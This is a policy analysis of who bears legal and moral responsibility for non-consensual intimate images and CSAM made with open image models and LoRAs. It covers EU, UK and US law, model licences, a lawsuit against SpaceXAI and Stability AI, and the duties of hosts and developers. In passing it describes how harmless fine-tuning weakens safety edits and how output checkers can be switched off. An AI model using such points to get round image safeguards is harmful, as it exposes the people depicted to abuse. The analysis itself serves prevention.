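The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a host from liability for a user's illegal file if the host doesn't know about it, or removes it quickly after finding out. Hosts must give people a way to report content and tell uploaders why they removed something. The Act bars governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything users upload, so it doesn't require a site to scan every LoRA's weights. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create.

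The Act's definition of illegal content covers files as well as pictures. It includes any information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Whether a particular LoRA is illegal therefore depends on other laws, such as the new ban, so the uncertainty about files on their own also applies under the Act.

Britain's tool offences contain a similar exemption. A host commits no offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. Using a weight-based detector makes it less clear what a host knows. Most of the detector's flags could be false alarms, so a flag alone hardly amounts to knowledge, but a host that ignored its own flags would find it harder to claim ignorance. The storage exemption may not cover a site that runs a user's LoRA in its own image generator, because the site is then supplying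 its own service.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will require companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a notification and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The Act also lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, to internet services that can generate AI content. That would include a site with its own generator, but not software that runs only on a user's computer. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have presented draft regulations by then.

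In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gives certain platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The act covers realistic AI-made images as well as genuine ones. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for requests, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces these rules.

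That duty concerns pictures, so a woman who finds a likeness LoRA of herself could demand the removal of any intimate sample images, but the Act gives her no clear right to have the LoRA deleted. It is also debatable whether the Act covers a site devoted mainly to models. Its definition of covered services applies chiefly to those that provide a forum for user-generated content, and the examples it lists are messages, videos, images, games and audio files.

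American hosts may also be immune from lawsuits over what their users upload. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A host can argue that a LoRA is information of this kind, because a user trained it and the site only stores it.

Section 230 immunity doesn't cover content that a service helped create or develop. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied immunity to a website that had required users to answer discriminatory questions. By the same reasoning, a site that runs a LoRA on its own servers and returns a new picture has arguably helped create that picture. A plaintiff might instead sue over the design of the host's own product, as in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), where the same court allowed a claim over a Snapchat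 feature that displayed a user's speed. The argument for immunity is therefore stronger for a plain download page than for a built-in generator. Section 230 also doesn't protect against federal criminal prosecution.

In July 2026, after the AI Forensics study of image-editing tools on Hugging Face, France's commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the company to the European Commission, to the police reporting service Pharos and to Arcom, which regulates online platforms in France, Loupia reports. A referral is a request for an authority to look into a matter, not a finding that the company broke the law.

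The new EU ban took effect about four months later. AI Forensics had argued that it would miss the tools it targets because they are on Hugging Face and don't need to be apps, according to Stan. The ban's wording doesn't obviously leave that gap, since a Hugging Face Space is a working program and looks like an AI system. But a regulator would have to decide whether the provider is Hugging Face or the possibly anonymous user who set up the Space.

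### People who make or request pictures

The law increasingly punishes users for what they do, whatever software they use. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one (Ministry of Justice, 2026). The ban on requests applies to people who post a photograph on a forum for someone else to alter. Making an indecent fake photograph of a child was already a crime in Britain.

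The Take It Down Act makes it a US federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images or threaten to publish them, but not to create one of an adult and keep it private. Federal law on child sexual abuse material is stricter and covers pictures altered to show an identifiable child.

The EU ban covers using a prohibited system, but the AI Act as adopted in 2024 exempts people from its user obligations when they act for purely personal, non-professional reasons. National criminal law has to deal with most of these users. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing manipulated intimate images. Like the American law, it mainly covers publication.

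### What licences add

Developers can also restrict their models by contract. The first Stable Diffusion models came with CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a "responsible AI licence" that lets people use and change the model for free but forbids certain uses, such as exploiting or harming minors and harassing other people. The licence doesn't forbid sexual images in general, although a fake made to humiliate someone would breach it.

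Anyone who passes on the model, or a derivative of it, has to impose the same restrictions on the next user. The licence defines derivatives broadly, and a LoRA trained on the model probably counts as one. The restrictions therefore apply in principle to every fine-tuned version, though a user several steps down the chain may never have seen them.

A licence also needs someone willing to enforce it. Whoever granted the licence can sue, but a woman whose likeness a stranger has misused generally can't enforce a contract between two other parties. The copyright notice for the original Stable Diffusion release names two researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, and other contributors. To enforce the licence, they would have to identify an anonymous user, prove the breach and pay for the lawsuit. A copyright infringement claim would be harder still, because courts have not settled whether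 copyright protects trained weights.

A developer also cannot easily tighten a licence later. The copyright licence in OpenRAIL-M is permanent and irrevocable. When Stability AI banned sexually explicit uses in July 2025, Civitai had to respond because it was running Stability AI's models as a business. But someone with an old copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a home computer still had the original terms.

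Licences work best against companies, which can be identified and have something to lose. Black Forest Labs can require a business that licenses its most capable models to run filters, and can end the contract if the business refuses. The same requirement has little effect on someone already willing to break criminal law.

### The lawsuit against SpaceXAI and Stability AI

An American lawsuit may test how far a developer is liable for what users do with its model. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over Grok in a federal court in California on 16 March 2026, according to *AI-generated Child Pornography Deepfake Litigation* (2026), a page by their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. In July, two more plaintiffs joined the suit, and Stability AI became a defendant alongside xAI, by then called SpaceXAI.

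The plaintiffs allege that people they knew used the companies' models to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into CSAM. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, acting negligently, designing defective products and creating a public nuisance. The plaintiffs want money and stronger safeguards. Their allegations had not been tested at trial when the suit expanded.

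The claims against the two companies differ because SpaceXAI runs a service and could see what its users asked for, while the other company publishes weights. The complaint alleges that one man made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single childhood photograph, and that SpaceXAI sent only one report about the victim to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It also alleges that the report contained none of the images, and that the company didn't supply the man's internet address when officials asked. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

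Stability AI usually can't see what people do with its open models. The complaint alleges that an app used against the Tennessee plaintiffs relied on the company's image-making tools. It also alleges that the company could have limited its models' ability to produce CSAM but chose not to in later releases. According to Lieff Cabraser, the lawyers also allege that Stability AI trained its models on CSAM. The company called any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority "categorically wrong" and said it has put robust safeguards in place.

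To succeed against Stability AI, the plaintiffs would probably have to connect its decisions to these particular images. The person who made them used an app whose developer may have fine-tuned the model or loaded a LoRA. The complaint about the model's design is stronger if the original release could already produce such images. If someone else's changes added that ability, the court would have to consider whether Stability AI should have foreseen those changes and could have done anything effective about them.

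Thiel's discovery of illegal material in LAION-5B gives the claim about training data some support. But it does not establish which of those images were used to train a given Stability AI model, or that they gave the model an ability it would otherwise have lacked.

The evidence on whether later releases were less safe is mixed. The plaintiffs' lawyer Annika Martin argues that Stability AI weakened its safeguards after users rejected Stable Diffusion 2. The company did loosen its filter for version 2.1, and Michigan Public cites a study in which a more recent model produced a higher proportion of sexual or otherwise unsuitable pictures than version 2. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, a checker flagged fewer pictures from SDXL than from version 2.1. The results may concern different models and prompts, and neither measures the ability to produce CSAM.

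## Arguments over how responsibility should be divided

The law determines who can be punished or sued, but people disagree about who should prevent the harm. This is hard to decide because the people who make the parts of an image generator seldom see those parts working together.

Suppose a company edits a base model to avoid nudity and releases it. An illustrator trains a watercolour LoRA on harmless paintings. Someone else trains a likeness LoRA on ordinary portraits of an actress, and volunteers write an interface that can load both files. A user loads both LoRAs and asks for a nude picture of the actress. The watercolour LoRA happens to weaken the safety edit, as Kim and colleagues' Pokémon LoRAs did, and the likeness LoRA supplies the face. The company had tested its model alone, the people who trained the LoRAs had looked at a few samples, and the volunteers had checked that files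 loaded, but nobody had tested the combination.

Each of the five contributions was necessary for this picture. If responsibility depended only on causation, the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory, would give each contributor a fifth of it. The illustrator, who had no reason to expect any of this, would bear as much as the user who asked for the picture. People who argue about responsibility therefore also consider factors such as foresight, control and intent.

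Two practical questions help in comparing their positions. One is whether a contributor could have prevented the harm at reasonable cost. The other is whether a refusal to take part would have changed the outcome, since the user might have found a substitute. If $N$ people would misuse something and a share $s$ of them can get the same result elsewhere, withholding it stops

$$N(1-s)$$

of them. With 1,000 such people and $s=0.9$, a refusal stops 100.

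### How modular work moves harm elsewhere

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but nearly always thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, which means dividing software into parts that people can build and reuse without knowing how the rest works. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages developers to see whatever happens outside their own part as outside their responsibility.

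The engineers' reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to produce gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company that sold finished virtual-reality software was closer to the users but was glad that program managers dealt with them.

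The base developer and the illustrator could both give the toolmaker's answer. That answer suits the creator of the likeness LoRA less well, because a file that reproduces one woman's face has far fewer uses. The interviews covered professionals and open-source contributors, so they are weaker evidence about hobbyists who upload LoRAs under a pseudonym.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to tell where a failure began or who could repair it. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists supply chains that span several organisations among the conditions that prevent anyone from being accountable for AI.

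### Starting with the developer

A developer chooses the training data and the weights, and every later file builds on those choices. The developer is also the only contributor who can act before anyone else has a copy. People have shared likeness models openly since 2022, so a company that releases a generator now can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee them. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees similarly said that large companies with the resources for research must take responsibility for its unintended effects.

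The best-known commitments of this kind concern child safety. In April 2024, the non-profits Thorn (2024) and All Tech Is Human announced principles for developing, deploying and maintaining generative AI. Thorn lists eleven companies that have committed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. These include a host (Civitai) and a maker of image-generation software (Invoke) as well as developers. Hugging Face is not on the list, nor are Black Forest Labs, Alibaba and MiniMax, which make several of the leading open models.

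The commitments leave companies considerable discretion. Meta (2024) promised to follow the principles "as appropriate", and 404 Media's *Tech Companies Promise to Try to Do Something* called the initiative a "woefully inadequate response". Regular reporting makes the promises somewhat easier to check. Thorn says that Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic agreed to report every three months and the other eight companies every year. Companies can also adopt the principles' language without joining. Runway, which makes AI video tools and is not on Thorn's list, describes its approach as closely aligned with the principles (McDowell, 2026, *Our Approach to Child Safety*).

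In the case of the actress, the developer could probably have helped, with modest effort, by adding a safety edit designed to survive later training. The edit might have kept working when the watercolour LoRA was applied, and the user might not have known how to reverse it. It would be less effective against a more determined user, because older models without such an edit are still available.

Older models are not perfect substitutes for newer ones. Hawkins and colleagues found that in December 2024, only four months after FLUX came out, 44.3% of FLUX LoRAs on Civitai were likeness models. Thousands of likeness LoRAs already existed for Stable Diffusion, and people would have had little reason to make new ones if those had worked equally well. A developer therefore can't assume that a better model adds no harm just because worse ones are already available.

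### What an open release adds

Supporters of open models reply that critics should count only the harm a release adds, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked at organisations that publish, host or promote open models, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Open Source Initiative, though they wrote in their own names.

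Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

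The method does not always support open release. The team judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders can use the same tools, but considerable for NCII. People had long made fake nudes with Photoshop, and one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised pictures of women before modern image generators appeared. Open models made it possible to fine-tune for a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with little skill can use it.

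Kapoor and colleagues considered it infeasible for governments to stop open image generators from spreading, because many already run on a phone or laptop. They thought it both feasible and justified to crack down on the distribution of models tailored to make NCII. That would cover a LoRA advertised for undressing people, but a likeness LoRA trained on ordinary portraits is a harder case.

They also describe what users and researchers would lose under restrictions. People can run an open model without sending private data to a company, and researchers can study it without filters that interfere with their experiments. Users can also decide what an open model may produce, whereas the developer of a closed model decides for everyone. That choice benefits an artist whose nude figure studies a hosted service refuses to generate. It matters less when a picture shows a real person, who has a stronger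 claim than the user to decide how she appears.

The result of a marginal-risk analysis depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. A new image generator adds a great deal of risk compared with Photoshop, but it may add little compared with last year's open generator, and a developer can truthfully say so every year. These small increases can together turn faking an image from a skilled job into a casual one. If each release cuts the work needed for a convincing fake by 20%, then after ten releases the work has fallen to $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of what it was, and a task that once took ten hours takes about one.

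Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also assumes that someone will coordinate the response. In their example of NCII, developers would need to work with social media companies and sites such as Civitai.

### Hosts and the files they can see

*Unmoderated by Design: How Hugging Face Enables NCII*, by Bouchaud and Semenzin, focuses on the host's responsibility, though it states that it is not making a legal accusation. A host has practical advantages over a developer. It can see a file's name, its description and any complaints about it, and it can act after release, when the developer no longer can.

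Wagner and Cetinic give another reason to focus on hosts. A file on a model-sharing site can be used to make an unlimited number of pictures, so removing one file may prevent more harm than removing one picture from a social network. Adapters such as LoRAs made up 94% of the files they counted on Civitai.

Deciding which files to remove is harder. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Gorwa and Veale distinguish between judging a model by its intended use, its realised use and its potential use. Judged by intended use, the watercolour LoRA in the actress's case is harmless, and so is the likeness LoRA if its author described it as a tribute. Realised use would count against the likeness LoRA, but the host learns of that use only if somebody posts the result or complains. Potential use would count against the likeness LoRA immediately, but also against most base models and many innocent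 files.

A clear rule makes moderation easier. When Civitai allowed likeness models of adults, it prohibited photorealistic depictions of minors. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce such depictions, although they looked mainly at names and descriptions. They also cite Civitai's report that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM and was removing five to ten models a month. Yet the site had tens of thousands of celebrity models. The difference suggests that these stayed online more because Civitai allowed them than because it couldn't remove them.

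Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts ban repeat offenders and require evidence of consent for any model of a real person. Bans could help because, in their data, repeat uploaders were about half of the people who had uploaded celebrity models but were responsible for about 96% of those models. Some banned users would return under new names, but they would lose their followers and have to upload everything again.

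Hosts often object that users will go elsewhere, and Gorwa and Veale describe off-site downloads and peer-to-peer sharing as ways around removal. The objection is weaker than it looks when several hosts make it at once. In a hypothetical case, two sites offer the same likeness LoRA and 1,000 people want to misuse it. If only one site removes the file, 900 of them get it from the other, so each site is right to conclude that removing it alone stops only 100 people. If both remove it, perhaps 400 find a copy in an archive and 600 give up, six times as many as either site would stop alone.

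### Authors and users

A third position holds the people who make or combine files for a harmful purpose mainly responsible. Open-source developers often take some version of this view. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said of open-source software that "the whole point is you can't control that". The user knows what the picture is for and usually knows whether the person in it has agreed. Holding users responsible also leaves everyone else free to use the same tools.

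The user has the least excuse, first because they lose nothing by not making the picture. A developer or host can also say that someone else would have supplied the tool, but the user can seldom say that someone else would have made the picture. If the victim is a classmate, for example, perhaps nobody else wants such a picture of her.

The maker of a likeness LoRA could also have refrained without losing anything, but the effect depends on whom the LoRA depicts. Wagner and Cetinic's counts for Civitai average roughly two adapters per real person depicted. An actress may have several, so one maker's restraint changes little. But if a woman has only a few thousand followers, a LoRA that has not yet been uploaded may be the only one of her, so withholding it could prevent any from circulating.

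The illustrator, by contrast, could have discovered the problem only by testing her watercolour LoRA for nudity, perhaps with other people's files loaded as well. That is a lot to ask of someone who paints landscapes. It would be more reasonable to expect her to record what she trained on, so that others could test the file.

Relying on users has practical weaknesses, because most penalties come after the picture exists and many users are anonymous. Even if the user is most to blame, other people can also have a duty to prevent the same harm.

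### Sharing duties by knowledge and control

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper, proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It concerns regulated organisations that use AI, which would remain primarily responsible. But it notes that they may not know about a risk, because a supplier kept it confidential, because the supplier didn't know either, or because the risk arose only when several parts interacted, as in the illustrator's case.

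Applied to the case of the actress, the four criteria would lead to something like this:

| Contributor | What they know | What they control | A reasonable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | How the model behaves, and how people misused earlier ones | Training data, weights and time of release | Test the model with add-ons and publish the results |
| Author of the watercolour LoRA | The training pictures | The file | Describe the training pictures |
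| Author of the likeness LoRA | Whose face it is, and whether she agreed | Whether the file exists | Get consent |
| Makers of the interface | What the software loads and checks | The default settings | Turn on an output checker by default |
| Host | Labels, complaints and download counts | Access to the file | Require proof of consent and act on complaints |
| User | The purpose of the picture | The prompt and the final result | Don't make it |

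Interface makers are easy to overlook when dividing responsibility. They can't stop a user from switching off an output checker, but the user would have to do so deliberately. Widder and Nafus call this kind of obstacle friction. One team in their study removed features that would have made it too easy to turn a program that finds faces into one that identifies them. The engineers knew someone could still build the second program, but thought it was worth making that harder. Friction suits open-weight models well because it doesn't require safeguards to be permanent.

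*No One to Blame* warns that when many people share responsibility, it may become so diluted that nobody has to answer for the outcome. The remedy is to give each party a specific task that others can check, such as turning on an interface's output checker by default, rather than a general duty to "take child safety seriously". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that policymakers also consider how a system was released when they assign duties. A company that runs the actress's LoRA on its own servers controls the prompt filter, the generator and the output checker, so it should carry several of these duties.

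### What developers could owe without a permanent safeguard

Even if no safeguard in an open model is permanent, developers may still have responsibilities after making a reasonable attempt. Kapoor and colleagues observe that nobody has settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they are leaving to others. Developers can do that accurately only if they know how their models behave after people modify them.

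The most direct way to find out is to test the model with add-ons before release. No LoRAs exist for the new model at that stage, so the developer would have to train some on the subjects people usually choose, such as drawing styles, characters and portraits of consenting adults. The developer should include harmless material that resembles what it removed, because erased content is most likely to return there. Image prompts, control maps and image-to-image need separate tests. Early access for outside toolmakers would help. Software for training LoRAs supported FLUX 3 Image Klein on the day the model came out, which suggests some outsiders had it beforehand.

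Testing would take little computing for a company that can train a base model. Testing 20 LoRAs at three strengths with 500 prompts each takes 30,000 pictures, or about 42 hours on one graphics processor at five seconds a picture. Testing all 190 pairs at a single strength would take 95,000 pictures and about 132 hours. The developer still could not test everything. Even if a LoRA produced no unsafe pictures in 500 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. But a test of this size would have a good chance of catching a rise in unsafe pictures as large as the fivefold one that Kim and colleagues found after harmless training.

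Legal limits are a bigger obstacle to testing than cost. In a 2025 presentation, Thorn listed the unclear legal status of adversarial testing for images and video among the main difficulties in assessing models, along with the lack of standard test sets. A developer can test for adult nudity with generated faces, but for CSAM it would have to rely on lawful proxies, which give less certain results.

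The developer could publish the results in the model card, the document that describes a model's training, uses and limits. A useful entry would give the rate of unsafe pictures for the released model, after ordinary LoRA training and with image prompts, and list anything the developer had not tested. An illustrator could then see that the nudity edit tends to weaken, and a host could decide to run an output checker. Publishing the figures might also show people which safeguards are weakest. The developer can reduce that risk by leaving out the prompts and training details, and people who want to defeat a safeguard can run their own tests anyway.

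Widder and Nafus suggest letting later developers add to a model card as the model changes hands. Someone who makes a LoRA could record how it affects the base model's safeguards, and the next developer would receive that record. This would require better documentation habits than developers have now. Africa and colleagues found that most of the LoRAs they surveyed lacked a detailed training record, and some of the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed regarded model cards as paperwork for contractors.

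Staged release would give the developer time to act on what it learns at each stage. The developer could first offer the model as a hosted service that accepts customers' LoRAs, then license the weights to identified companies, and publish them only after fixing the failures that appeared. A hosted service limited to text prompts would reveal much less, since the problems considered here arise mainly when people add their own components or images. The restrictions at each stage also have to work until the next stage begins. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA language model, released in March 2023 with restrictions on who could use it, as evidence that these are hard to enforce. If a licensee leaks the weights, the developer can end the contract, but the weights are already public.
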